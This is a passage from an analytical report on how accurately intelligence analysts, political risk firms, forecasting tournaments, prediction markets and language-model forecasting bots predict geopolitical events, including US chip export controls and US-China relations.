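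The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they considered likely happened more often than they said, and events they considered unlikely happened less often. They were more underconfident on harder and more important forecasts, but this did not differ by seniority. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts were cautious because they had to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical officials. That would also help explain why they differed from the overconfident officials in the 2025 research, but nobody has tested this explanation by comparing reviewed and unreviewed forecasts on the same questions.

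Mandel and Barnes could correct much of the underconfidence with a formula that pushes probabilities away from 50%:

corrected probability = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

With the parameter a set to 2.2, the best-fitting value, a forecast of 75% becomes about 92%, and one of 25% about 8%. This reduced the typical deviation from perfect calibration from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. Mandel and Barnes warn other organisations not to copy this correction without first studying their own forecasts. In the 2012 documents, for instance, only about 80% of the events given a 90% chance happened. The formula would have raised those forecasts to 99% and worsened their Brier score from 0.17 to about 0.20.

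The exclusions probably do not explain the good result. When Mandel and Barnes gave partial credit for the unclear outcomes, the Brier score rose only to 0.090. When they instead counted the vaguely worded forecasts as 50%, it rose to 0.097.

But the study was not fully independent. Barnes directed the division when the research began, as Mandel explained in the magazine *Policy Options*, and Barnes also classified its analysts as junior or senior. The Canadian government has released the probabilities and outcomes as a data set, *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2026), so outsiders can check the arithmetic. However, the data set's listed contents do not include the wording of the questions, which outsiders would need to judge how hard the questions were.

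### Were the questions easy?

Tetlock and Mellers (2014) suspect in *Judging political judgment* that many of the questions behind the Canadian forecasts were easy. They note that 96% of the forecasts looked less than a year ahead, while many in Tetlock's earlier research looked ahead five years or more. More than half of the Canadian forecasts had a Brier score of 0 or 0.01, which is perfect or nearly so. Experts rated the questions' difficulty only afterwards, when events that had not happened may have looked as if they were never going to happen.

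The base rate doesn't show how difficult the forecasts were, because it depends partly on their wording. An uncertainty of 0.240 means that either 40% or 60% of the events happened, a fairly balanced mix. If a report says that a president will not win re-election, however, the defeat counts as an event that happened. One of the published examples is a forecast that two countries were very unlikely to start an offensive war within six months. Almost anyone could have got that right by assuming that nothing would change.

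Mandel and Barnes (2017) addressed the objection in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*. They drew 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports and could code 2,013 of them by translating expressions such as "likely" into numbers. The forecasts again showed very good calibration and discrimination, and were again underconfident. Mandel and Barnes then tested in two ways whether the questions were easy. If analysts had padded the reports with obvious forecasts, the key judgements at the front should have been less accurate than the rest, but they were just as accurate. If the good scores came mainly from near-certainties, forecasts of at most 5% or at least 95% should have had the best discrimination, but they discriminated worse than the less certain forecasts.

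These results make it unlikely that trivial forecasts explain the whole record. They do not show how much better the analysts were than an informed outsider, because key judgements can be easy too. Mandel and Barnes compared the forecasts with several guessing strategies, and the analysts did much better even when every uncodable forecast counted as 50%. Giving the same questions to people outside the government would have been a stronger test. A cautious reading is that analysts whose work is reviewed and who are accountable for it can forecast regional politics very well up to a year ahead. This is encouraging for questions such as whether a Malaysian government will survive until spring. However, the first study covered only the Middle East and Africa, and neither study has published results for export controls.

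### The dispute over the American prediction market

American agencies have also tried producing probabilities with a prediction market on a classified network. Government analysts bet points on future events, and the market price served as the probability. Stastny and Lehner took 99 questions from 41 intelligence reports published between 2012 and 2014 and posted them on the market. Five experienced analysts inferred probabilities from the reports, though at most four of them assessed any one question. The market's average error was 0.302, compared with 0.416 for the probabilities inferred from the reports.

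The market had an obvious advantage, because its participants could use news that had appeared since each report. Stastny and Lehner checked whether this explained the market's lead. The lead was smallest when the delay before posting was longest, although newer information should have made it larger. They also asked the readers to update the inferred probabilities for recent events, which reduced the average error only to 0.394.

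Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, objected to the inference step. The readers had stated their own probabilities before reading each report, and these correlated at 0.52 with the probabilities they then inferred. Mandel also compared Brier scores, counting each reader's answer separately:

| Source of the probabilities | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own view, before reading the report | 0.194 |
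| Inferred from the report | 0.252 |
| Readers' own view, after reading the report | 0.150 |

The readers working alone were about as accurate as the market, and became less accurate only when they had to infer someone else's probability. Mandel thinks the difficulty of that task may have added errors that the report writers never made.

*A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)* (Lehner and Stastny, 2019) argues that a correlation does not prove bias. If someone guesses Toronto's monthly temperatures and then copies an official forecast, the two lists will correlate because summers are warmer than winters. A better test compares how closely readers' inferred probabilities match their own views with how closely they match other readers' views. The average correlations were 0.43 and 0.26, respectively, which suggests that bias explains only about 12% of the variation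 (0.43² − 0.26²). The researchers added that they had scored the reports as readers understood them, regardless of what the writers meant.

Lehner and Stastny's reply largely answers the charge of bias, but it also narrows their original claim to the market being more accurate than what readers inferred from the reports. The study doesn't show that the market was more accurate than the analysts who wrote the reports would have been if they had written down numbers, or that it succeeded because it pooled many opinions. The narrower claim still matters to a company buying a political risk report, because the company has only the text. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, the inferred probabilities differed by 50 percentage points or more. Those readers were professional analysts, and most clients would probably find the reports harder to interpret.

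Neither side stressed that the reports and the market both overestimated the chances of the events. Only about 18 of the 99 events happened. Counting each question once, a forecaster who gave every event an 18% chance would have had a Brier score of 0.15. Based on the published probability bands, the market scored about 0.14 and the reports about 0.22. Nobody could have known the exact base rate beforehand, but the reports' readers would have done better by assuming that most of the specific events described would not happen by the deadline.

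The reports were still useful apart from their forecasts. In 37 cases, a reader moved away from the probability the report implied, and in 32 of those the reader's forecast became more accurate. These readers had apparently learned from the report's analysis while rejecting its conclusion. The sample is small, but it lends some support to political risk firms' claim that clients benefit from context.

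### How much accuracy words lose

Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost when forecasters report a precise probability on a coarser scale. They took 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people in the US intelligence community's four-year tournament, rounded each forecast to the middle of its band, and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became. The table gives the median increase for all forecasters and for superforecasters, the top 2% of competitors each year.

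| Scale | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 203's seven bands | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Three bands, such as low, moderate and high confidence | 7.3% | 54.7% |
| Two bands, such as "we assess" or its opposite | 22.1% | 141.7% |

The best forecasters lose the most accuracy from rounding because they can tell a 2% chance from a 15% chance, and a three-band scale turns both into 17%. If the event doesn't happen, this rounding raises the squared error of the 2% forecast from 0.0004 to 0.028. Rounding to Directive 203's scale loses little accuracy because the bands at both ends are narrow.

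These figures assume that the reader knows the scale and converts each expression to the middle of its band, but readers often don't. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021), a review of the Canadian research, found that accuracy fell substantially if readers relied on their own interpretations of the words. The analysts' forecasts were accurate whether or not they had assigned the numbers themselves, so the loss occurred between writer and reader. The Canadian unit removed the numbers from its finished reports, so the 2014 result, a score of 0.074, measures the accuracy of the analysts' own judgments. The officials who read the reports may have come away with less accurate forecasts.

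A political risk firm would therefore probably gain more from agreeing with its clients on what "likely" means than from choosing between 67% and 70%. Firms that write only that something "will" or "could" happen lose much more information, because clients can infer little from those words beyond which side of 50% the firm favours, and may not be able to infer even that from "could".

### What commercial firms share with the Canadian unit

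Commercial firms have some form of review. Stratfor's analysts challenge each other's arguments, and participants at the 2020 conference described company teams in which colleagues reviewed every product. One training business reported that its corporate clients accepted 80 to 90% of its proposed standards without changes. But CENTRA Technology also records that the standards are voluntary and unenforceable. A group of bank analysts who adapted the official list dropped the requirement to explain whether a judgement had changed since earlier reports. Without that explanation, readers will find it harder to notice when a firm has abandoned a forecast.

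Numerical estimates are much less common. WestExec's estimate of a 65% chance of a strike on Iran was an exception, and the annual lists from Eurasia Group and RANE mostly use verbal probabilities. Firms with former intelligence analysts on staff know how to attach numbers to these words, so they probably lack the incentive to do it.

Records of whether forecasts came true are rare. Stratfor's graders mark forecasts as hits or misses, but they can't measure calibration because the forecasts don't include probabilities. According to the conference report, consultants' responsibilities typically end when they deliver the product. Mandel and Irwin found that most intelligence organisations also do not track their accuracy, and so do not know how accurate they are. A former official's experience at such an agency is therefore weak evidence of forecasting skill.

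The Canadian unit's example suggests that a firm could keep a record of its forecasts without changing what its clients read. The unit's numerical probabilities stayed in internal drafts, where analysts used them as a reminder of what their words were supposed to mean. Fifteen people produced more than 200 scorable forecasts a year this way, alongside their ordinary work. A firm with a team that size could find out within two years whether its "likely" forecasts about chip rules come true as often as its "likely" forecasts about elections.

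## Forecasting tournaments, prediction markets and language models

Forecasting tournaments show who forecasts better, because many people give probabilities on the same questions and the organisers score them all on the outcomes. A record like the Canadian unit's shows only how accurate one group was. Tournaments have shown that well-chosen amateurs can forecast politics well, and that part of their skill comes from habits other people can learn. In 2026 the best AI systems became roughly as accurate as the best human forecasters. Nobody knows where political risk firms would rank, because they have not published forecasts on the same questions.

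### Tetlock's study of experts

In the 1980s, Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed about how the Cold War was going, which raised the question of what made them experts, as Harford recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026). Tetlock spent about two decades collecting their forecasts and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The 284 participants, who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, made roughly 28,000 forecasts. They typically divided 100% probability among three outcomes, such as a rise, a fall or little change. On average, they did about as well as someone who gave each outcome the same probability.

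*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) summarizes Tetlock's finding that people who forecast outside their own field were no less accurate than those who claimed expertise in the subject. The paper also points out that Tetlock's experts had no reward for accuracy, no training in probability, little practice and no prompt feedback. Tetlock's study therefore doesn't show how well experts could forecast under better conditions. Most political risk analysts probably work in conditions similar to those in the study, since clients rarely ask for a scored record.

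### How a tournament works

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, had five university groups compete to forecast world events. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one of them, the Good Judgment Project. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the randomised experiments that the project ran during the tournament. The first year began with 2,246 participants, who all had a university degree and received a flat payment regardless of accuracy.

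A forecasting tournament begins with questions whose answers an outsider can verify. One question was whether Italy's Silvio Berlusconi would resign, lose re-election or a confidence vote, "or otherwise vacate office" before 1 January 2012. The last phrase avoided arguments about how he left. The project's questions stayed open for 102 days on average.

Participants give a probability and can change it until the question closes. The score is a daily average, so someone who says 90% and never returns is scored on 90% every day. Many people updated too little. Their forecasts of 100% were right only about 70% of the time when made in the first fifth of the period a question was open, compared with about 90% in the last fifth.

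The project randomly assigned some participants to about 45 minutes of training. The more effective of its two courses taught them to look for similar past cases, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. The project also assigned some people to work alone and others to online teams, whose members shared news and criticised each other's reasoning. After the first year, it put the most accurate 2%, the superforecasters, into five elite teams of 12.

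The table shows average Brier scores in the second year. Mellers and colleagues used the scale from 0 to 2, so these figures are half of theirs.

| Group | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Team, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
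| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle weeks, training cut the score of people working alone by about 8%. Working in a team cut it by 18%, and training and teamwork together cut it by 28%. Superforecasters' scores were about half those of untrained people working alone. Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week as untrained people working alone were in the last week.

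Participants chose which questions to answer, so these raw averages are not fully comparable. When the researchers compared people on the same questions, the benefits of training and teams remained. The superforecasters' lead is harder to explain, because the project selected them for accuracy and then gave them excellent colleagues. Their results did not fall back towards the average in the second year, as they should have if luck had produced their first-year results. They also worked harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams.

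Moore and colleagues later examined 494,552 forecasts from three years of the tournament. Participants' confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and training and teamwork together reduced the excess to 1 point. By then IARPA had stopped funding the other four groups because the Good Judgment Project was so far ahead.

A political risk firm could copy most of this cheaply, since it already has teams and 45 minutes of training costs very little. Selecting analysts by accuracy would be harder, because the firm would first have to score their forecasts.

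### Combining the forecasts

The organisers then combine individual forecasts into one. Suppose the company in Johor commissions a tournament question on whether its chips will get an American licence in time. Three forecasters answer 75%, 70% and 50%. The first has the best record and gets a weight of 1, while the others get 0.5 each:

weighted average = (1 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.50) / 2 = 0.675

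The next step pushes the average, p, away from 50% with the formula pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), which corrected the Canadian analysts' underconfidence. With a = 2, the average of 0.675 becomes 0.456 / (0.456 + 0.106), or about 0.81.

This adjustment makes sense when forecasters know different things. Suppose the chance is 50% before any evidence, and two people each find an independent clue that would raise it to 70%. Both forecast 70%, so their average is 70%. But each clue multiplies the odds by 7/3, so someone with both clues would have odds of 49 to 9, or about 84%. The formula gives the same answer with a = 2. If both people had got their clue from the same newspaper article, the right answer would still be 70%, and a should be 1.

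The choice of *a* can therefore decide what a client does. The company in Johor breaks even at 70%, so it should build at 81% but not at the average of 67.5%. Organisers have to choose *a* by checking which value worked best on earlier questions.

Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, tested a cautious version on 303 of the project's questions. The method drops the oldest 28% of forecasts on each question and gives more weight to people who have been accurate and who update often. It then applies the formula with a = 1.5, which would turn 67.5% into 75%. The combined forecast was better than any of the more elaborate statistical models in the test at distinguishing events that happened from those that did not.

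### Experts against skilled generalists

Many superforecasters had no special knowledge of the countries in their questions, which is a problem for firms that sell expertise. Martin cites a review that ranked the signs of a good forecaster, with accuracy on earlier questions first and expertise (measured, for example, by a knowledge test) last.

Martin also repeats the well-known claim that the Good Judgment Project was more accurate than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information. That claim comes from comparing the project's best combined forecasts with prices on the agencies' internal market. The project's advantage may have come from its aggregation method, so the result does not show that superforecasters beat specialists when both groups' forecasts are combined in the same way.

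In a more direct comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts in 2022 to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. With so few questions, a fairly large difference could have gone unnoticed.

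Defenders of expertise can also point to the Canadian analysts, who were regional specialists and forecast very well. These comparisons favour generalists in one respect, because researchers select superforecasters for their past accuracy but usually select experts for their credentials. Experts with equally good records might do better still. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge of Greek politics helped people forecast whether Greece would leave the euro. Generalists also depend on what specialists publish.

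The evidence shows that knowledge is a poor guide to who will forecast well, not that it is useless. On chip controls, for example, a generalist can count how often BIS has tightened its rules, while a former official may know which draft is awaiting a signature. A client should want both kinds of information, but should trust the former official's probabilities only if that person has a record of accurate forecasts.

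### Prediction markets and their failures

In a prediction market, forecasters' influence depends on how much money they stake rather than on weights set by an organiser. Suppose a contract pays $1 if BIS drops the licence requirement for Malaysia by the end of 2027, and it trades at 30 cents. A trader who thinks the chance is 45% expects to gain 15 cents per contract, and buying pushes the price up. The price can therefore be read as a probability. Polymarket uses real money and Manifold uses play money (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*).

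Prices on popular questions are often accurate. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum analysis, Dominus (2026) calculated a Brier score of 0.077 for the prices or crowd forecasts on 3,175 questions from four forecasting platforms, compared with 0.084 ten days earlier. But about half the questions had a price within five points of 0 or 100%, so many were easy.

Obscure questions attract little trading. If traders are offering only $500 worth of Malaysia contracts at prices between 30 and 50 cents, anyone can raise the apparent probability to 50% by spending $500. A data centre developer might spend that much to reassure lenders. If enough other traders are watching, they could profit by correcting the price. Long waits also distort prices. At an interest rate of 4%, a contract certain to pay $1 in a year is worth only about 96 cents today. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*,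 complains that markets cover few questions beyond those of general interest.

Traders with money at stake also fight over resolution criteria. In March 2025, Polymarket traders were betting on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. The contract resolved as "yes", although the two governments did not sign a deal until 30 April. Holders of a digital token vote on disputed outcomes, and one large holder cast about a quarter of the votes. A few months later, traders argued over whether a jacket worn by Ukraine's president counted as a suit. In such cases, the price partly reflects how traders expect the token holders to vote. A contract on whether Washington will "scrap" a chip rule would invite the same kind of dispute.

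People with inside information can profit at other traders' expense. In October 2025, the price on María Corina Machado winning the Nobel Peace Prize rose from under 5% to over 70% in the hours before the announcement. In January 2026, an anonymous Polymarket account made more than $400,000 by betting on the fall of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, shortly before American forces captured him. Such trades make the market more accurate for someone who only reads the prices, but the improvement may come only hours before the event, which is too late for a company planning a data centre. And if ordinary traders expect to lose to officials who have seen the next export rule, they will stay away, and trading will become even thinner.

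### Language models catch up with the best humans

A forecasting bot is a program that uses one or more language models to search for news and estimate probabilities. Metaculus compares the ten best bots with ten "Pros", people whom it pays to forecast because of their strong records. Both groups answer the same questions about events that have not happened yet, and the bots can't see the Pros' answers. For a yes-or-no question that resolves "yes", the score is:

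score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

A negative score means the bots gave the true outcome a lower probability than the Pros did. The last column below converts each average score into the probability the bots would give an outcome that the Pros put at 70%.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' equivalent of the Pros' 70% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
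| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70% |

In the latest results, published on 1 December (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), the remaining gap between Pros and bots was so small compared with the variation between questions that chance could easily explain it. Four Pros still beat every individual bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots did not help; a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

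The questions cover many subjects, including AI policy. One spring question, reported in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, was whether Anthropic, an American AI company, would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May 2026, and the answer was yes. The published results do not give a separate score for geopolitics.

In 2026, an AI system also won against a larger field, taking first place in the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). A year earlier, a bot that Metaculus entered placed 37th of 551. De Neufville argued in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but now thinks they are close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the leaderboards support the change of mind.

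### The dispute over ForecastBench

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, is the other main test. Half of its questions come from data series, such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores of 0.101 for the best language model and 0.081 for superforecasters in October 2025. A later update projected that the models would catch up in November 2026 if the trend continued.

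AI models caught up with superforecasters sooner than expected. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from markets. However, the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it compared the groups using a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect new predictions in autumn 2026.

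Good Judgment, which has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast*. It argued that the superforecasters had worked largely alone in 2024 and barely updated their forecasts, so they lacked two things that had made them good. The objection is serious because teams helped so much in the original tournament. But it does not apply to the Metaculus comparison, in which the Pros answered new questions and could talk to each other. Good Judgment also cited the Pros' large lead on Metaculus, which has since disappeared in the 2026 results.

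Its other objection is that the AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows participants a recent price for each market question, and one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. Dominus found that, of 527 ForecastBench entries with enough resolved questions, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price provided. After allowing for the number of tests, none was demonstrably more accurate. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the price.

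This matters to the company in Johor because no busy prediction market will cover its licence. ForecastBench also runs some basic models without showing them market prices, and their accuracy drops almost to that of answering 50% every time. Those models also lack access to news, so a good bot would do much better, but nobody has measured how much better on obscure questions about chip licences.

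Politics may also be harder for models than economics. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested models on 42 checkable questions at 11 moments in the first days of the Iran war, giving them only the news available at each moment. The models reasoned more reliably about economics and logistics than about ambiguous politics involving many actors. The paper is meant as a case study of reasoning, not a forecasting benchmark, and newer models may do better. Still, a decision about Malaysian chip licences looks more like the political questions the models found harder, since it involves a president, BIS, Nvidia and Congress.

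Conditional questions are another gap in the evidence. Clients often ask them, for example whether Washington will relax its rule if Malaysia passes a law on data centre inspections. Alexander thinks AI now equals or beats top humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but lists conditional ones among the remaining challenges.

### What a model adds to an existing forecast

A model can be useful even if it is less accurate than the forecast a client already has. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, combined the two with weights learned from earlier questions. With one model, the basic formula is:

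combined forecast = existing forecast + λ × (model's forecast − existing forecast)

If a consultant's forecast is 70%, a model's is 55% and the model's weight, λ, is 0.2, the combined forecast is 67%. Including the model helps when its forecasts tend to differ from the consultant's in the direction of the actual outcome.

On 4,974 questions, the best model's Brier score was about 25% worse than the existing forecasts' score. Those forecasts came mostly from markets and crowds. Adding the models still improved the existing forecasts by 3.35%. The models made larger corrections where fewer people had traded or forecast, which is encouraging for obscure questions. They added roughly half as much value if they were given the existing forecast first, so a client would do better to ask the model before showing it the consultant's report. The researchers tested fairly small models on past events,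 without web search, so today's best systems could add more or less.

Such a check costs very little. The 15 best bot makers in a Metaculus tournament in autumn 2025 spent about $1.40 per question, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research. Alexander estimates that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A political risk firm can offer much that a bot can't, including access to officials and long conversations. But if it also sells forecasts, its clients can now cheaply compare them with a bot's.

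### How leaked outcomes inflate results

Claims that AI had matched superforecasters appeared well before 2026, but many relied on tests on events that had already happened. Lee and colleagues describe two ways answers can leak into such tests. The model's training data may include the outcome, or a web search may return a page written after the event. For instance, a researcher might ask a model to forecast, as of October 2026, whether BIS would restrict chips for Malaysia. If a search returned an October article with a link to "Malaysia's new chip rule" that was added later, the link would reveal the answer.

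Even a modest leak of answers can greatly improve a model's score. Suppose a model's true Brier score is 0.101, but it has access to the answers to a fifth of the questions. If it scores 0 on those and averages 0.101 on the rest, its overall score improves to 0.8 × 0.101, or 0.081. That improvement would have closed the gap between the best model and the superforecasters on ForecastBench in October 2025.

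Telling a model to pretend that it doesn't know the outcome doesn't solve the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a test in which a 52% gap in Brier scores remained after this instruction. The safest approach is to ask about events that have not happened yet and wait for the outcomes, as Metaculus and ForecastBench do.

### A gap that came from mixing two averages

Test results can also understate how well language models forecast relative to experts. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, concluded that experts were far better than language models, with a Brier score of 0.023 against 0.135 for OpenAI's o3. But this compares the experts' median score across questions with the model's mean. The experts' mean was 0.157, worse than the model's.

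The median score doesn't reflect how bad a forecaster's worst mistakes are. Someone who always says 85%, and is right 85% of the time, scores 0.0225 on most questions and 0.7225 on the rest, which gives a median of 0.0225 but a mean of 0.1275. Coincidentally, Lu also reports a median of 0.0225 for the experts.

The corrected figures do not show that the model was better, because the experts answered only 157 questions and the model 334. On a second set, the experts averaged 0.122 on 41 questions, while the best model averaged 0.131 on 130. The study therefore provides no good evidence of a large gap in either direction.

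### Why these scores do not rank political risk firms

Brier scores from different studies do not show that superforecasters are twice as good as Stratfor, or that the Canadian analysts are better than both. The 14 prose documents scored in 2012, most of them Stratfor's, had a Brier score of about 0.20. The superforecasters had 0.095 in the middle weeks of a question, and the Canadian analysts had 0.074.

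Timing alone could produce differences of this size. The superforecasters' score fell from 0.125 to 0.035 between the first and last weeks of a question, whereas Stratfor could not revise its annual forecasts. Stratfor also chose its own subjects, while IARPA's competitors picked from a set list of questions.

Researchers can adjust a forecaster's score for difficulty only if they have another forecast to compare it with on every question. The superforecasters and the latest models on ForecastBench have no questions in common, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. For market questions, the institute can subtract the market price's squared error from the forecaster's. The superforecasters scored 0.083 on questions where the market scored 0.100, which gives an adjusted score of −0.017. Nobody can make this adjustment for Stratfor's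 statement that Sudan would be "a tense place" in 2011, because it had no market price.

Even the adjusted results need careful interpretation. Dominus found that the superforecasters' published rating on ForecastBench fell by 4.7 points in four months, although their forecasts had not changed. The rating fell because the pool of questions became harder.

### How many shared questions a fair test needs

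A fair test of a firm against its rivals would need many questions, even if they all answered the same ones with the same chances to update, because luck has a large effect on each result. In 2011 the Good Judgment Project asked whether there would be a deadly confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. Its best forecasters started at about 20%, in line with the base rate, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without one. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored worse on this question than untrained people working alone, although they were better forecasters overall.

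To estimate the number of questions, subtract one forecaster's squared gap from the other's on each question. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the true average difference is 0.03. To have an 80% chance of detecting it with the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, a test needs:

number of questions = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 / 0.03)² ≈ 350

A firm that publishes ten forecasts a year would need 35 years to supply them. The table shows the smallest average difference that tests of other sizes could reliably detect.

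| Shared questions | Detectable difference in Brier score |
|---|---|
| 10 (one annual list) | 0.18 |
| 38 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.06 |
| 350 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 |

A difference of 0.18 would separate a very good forecaster from one who does little better than answering 50% every time. One year's list is therefore enough to identify a very bad forecaster, but not the better of two competent ones.

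The calculation assumes that the questions are independent. Ten questions about one trade war may all depend on a single decision by the president, so they could provide little more information than one. A test on chip controls would need questions about different rules, countries and years.

In Metaculus's spring 2026 results, the Pros led the bots by 1.25 points over 99 questions, but the uncertainty ranged from a Pro lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. Given that much variation, confirming a true lead of 1.25 points would take more than 1,600 questions answered by both groups.

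A political risk firm that answered questions at the Canadian unit's pace would pass 350 in less than two years, instead of waiting 35 years. It would also need a rival willing to answer the same questions. A forecasting bot could fill that role for about $500.

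## What firms and intelligence agencies said about US-China AI competition

Political risk firms have not published answers to the questions that superforecasters and bots answer, but a client can still compare the firms' public forecasts with a free baseline, the assumption that relations between the United States and China will be much the same at the end of December as in early January. In its reports for 2023 to 2026, Eurasia Group clearly departed from this assumption once, when it forecast a breakdown in relations for 2025, with technology policy at the forefront. Its own media arm later called this the least accurate prediction in that year's report.

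### Public calls from 2023 to 2026

Eurasia Group has mostly told clients not to expect a crisis. According to GZERO Media's *A look back at Top Risks 2022*, its red herrings for that year included a second Cold War. After Washington cut off China's supply of advanced chips in October 2022, Eurasia Group's *Red Herrings* (2023) predicted that Beijing would want to contain the technology dispute, mainly because of its problems at home. *Red Herrings* (2024) expected "comparatively stable ties", even though it also expected Washington to add restrictions on Chinese chips and AI, and Beijing to respond with more controls on minerals.

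Bremmer and Kupchan (2025) then forecast that Donald Trump's return would end this stability. A year later, the firm again called a US-China conflict a red herring.

AI also has its own entry on each list, usually more about weak regulation or social harm than rivalry between states. Its rank fell while the technology grew more powerful, from third in Bremmer and Kupchan (2023), *Top Risks 2023*, to fourth in 2024 and eighth in both 2025 and 2026.

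Few other public lists are as detailed. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, gives each risk in its *Top Ten Global Risks for 2023* a probability and defines "medium" as a 50% chance. It expected differences over Taiwan and chips to persist.

| Year | Source | Public call | Outcome | No-change rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Eurasia Group | Technology dispute stays contained | Both sides added controls, but relations thawed | Same call |
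| 2023 | Stimson Center | Differences over Taiwan and chips persist | They did | Same call |
| 2024 | Eurasia Group | Stable ties despite new controls on chips and minerals | Right on both counts | Same call |
| 2024 | Eurasia Group | AI outruns regulation, and powerful models spread | Broadly right, but hard to measure | Same call |
| 2025 | Eurasia Group | Unmanaged decoupling | A sharp confrontation, then a truce | Better on the truce, worse on tariffs |
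| 2025 | Eurasia Group | AI develops without adequate safeguards | Broadly right | Same call |
| 2026 | Eurasia Group | US-China conflict is a red herring | Right so far: three summits, but continued chip disputes | Same call |
| 2026 | Eurasia Group | China may win the AI market through cheap power | No threshold to judge it by | Unclear |
| 2026 | Eurasia Group | AI companies adopt harmful business models | No threshold to judge it by | Unclear |
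| 2026 | RANE | Trade deal survives, with flare-ups over technology | Right so far | Same call |

A correct forecast shows little skill when it matches the no-change rule. The 2024 red herring is the best of these forecasts because it included predictions of what would get worse while relations held steady. In December 2024, Beijing did retaliate against American technology controls by restricting minerals.

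In the March 2025 Annual Threat Assessment, American intelligence agencies judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. "Almost certainly" applies only to the existence of the strategy, and the judgement includes no probability that the strategy will work. A company could therefore accept it without knowing whether to expect Chinese or American models to dominate its market in 2030.

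### Why the 2025 forecast failed

The forecast of a breakdown was a chain of four events. Trump would raise tariffs soon after taking office. China would retaliate more strongly than in his first term. Trump would persist, and each round would bring a harsher reply. Relations would then slide into "unmanaged decoupling", with the two economies separating faster than either government could control.

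The first two happened. Bremmer and Kupchan even put a number on the tariffs, which makes this part of the entry unusually easy to check. They expected the average rate on Chinese imports to reach about 25% by the end of 2025. Their illustration, which uses $426 billion of imports from 2023, works if one takes the top of each range they gave:

average tariff = (0.60 × 120 + 0.20 × 85 + 0.075 × 180 + 0 × 41) / 426 ≈ 24%

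Using the bottom of each range gives about 20%. The text describes the increase as roughly a doubling, but the illustration goes from 9% to 25%, which is nearly triple. A rise to 18% would therefore be scored as correct if the forecast is read as "double", but not if it is read as 25%.

Eurasia Group's 25% forecast was clearly too low. Trump raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145% in April 2025 before a truce in May brought them down. After meeting Xi Jinping in South Korea that October, he put the average at about 47%, though his figure may not use the same measure as Eurasia Group's. The Stimson Center had based its outlook for Trump's second term on his promised tariffs of 60% or more, which was closer to both the peak and the level after the October deal.

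Eurasia Group underestimated the shock to US-China relations and overestimated the lasting damage. GZERO Media concluded in December 2025 that relations had broken down "far more briefly than expected", because Trump backed off once Beijing retaliated.

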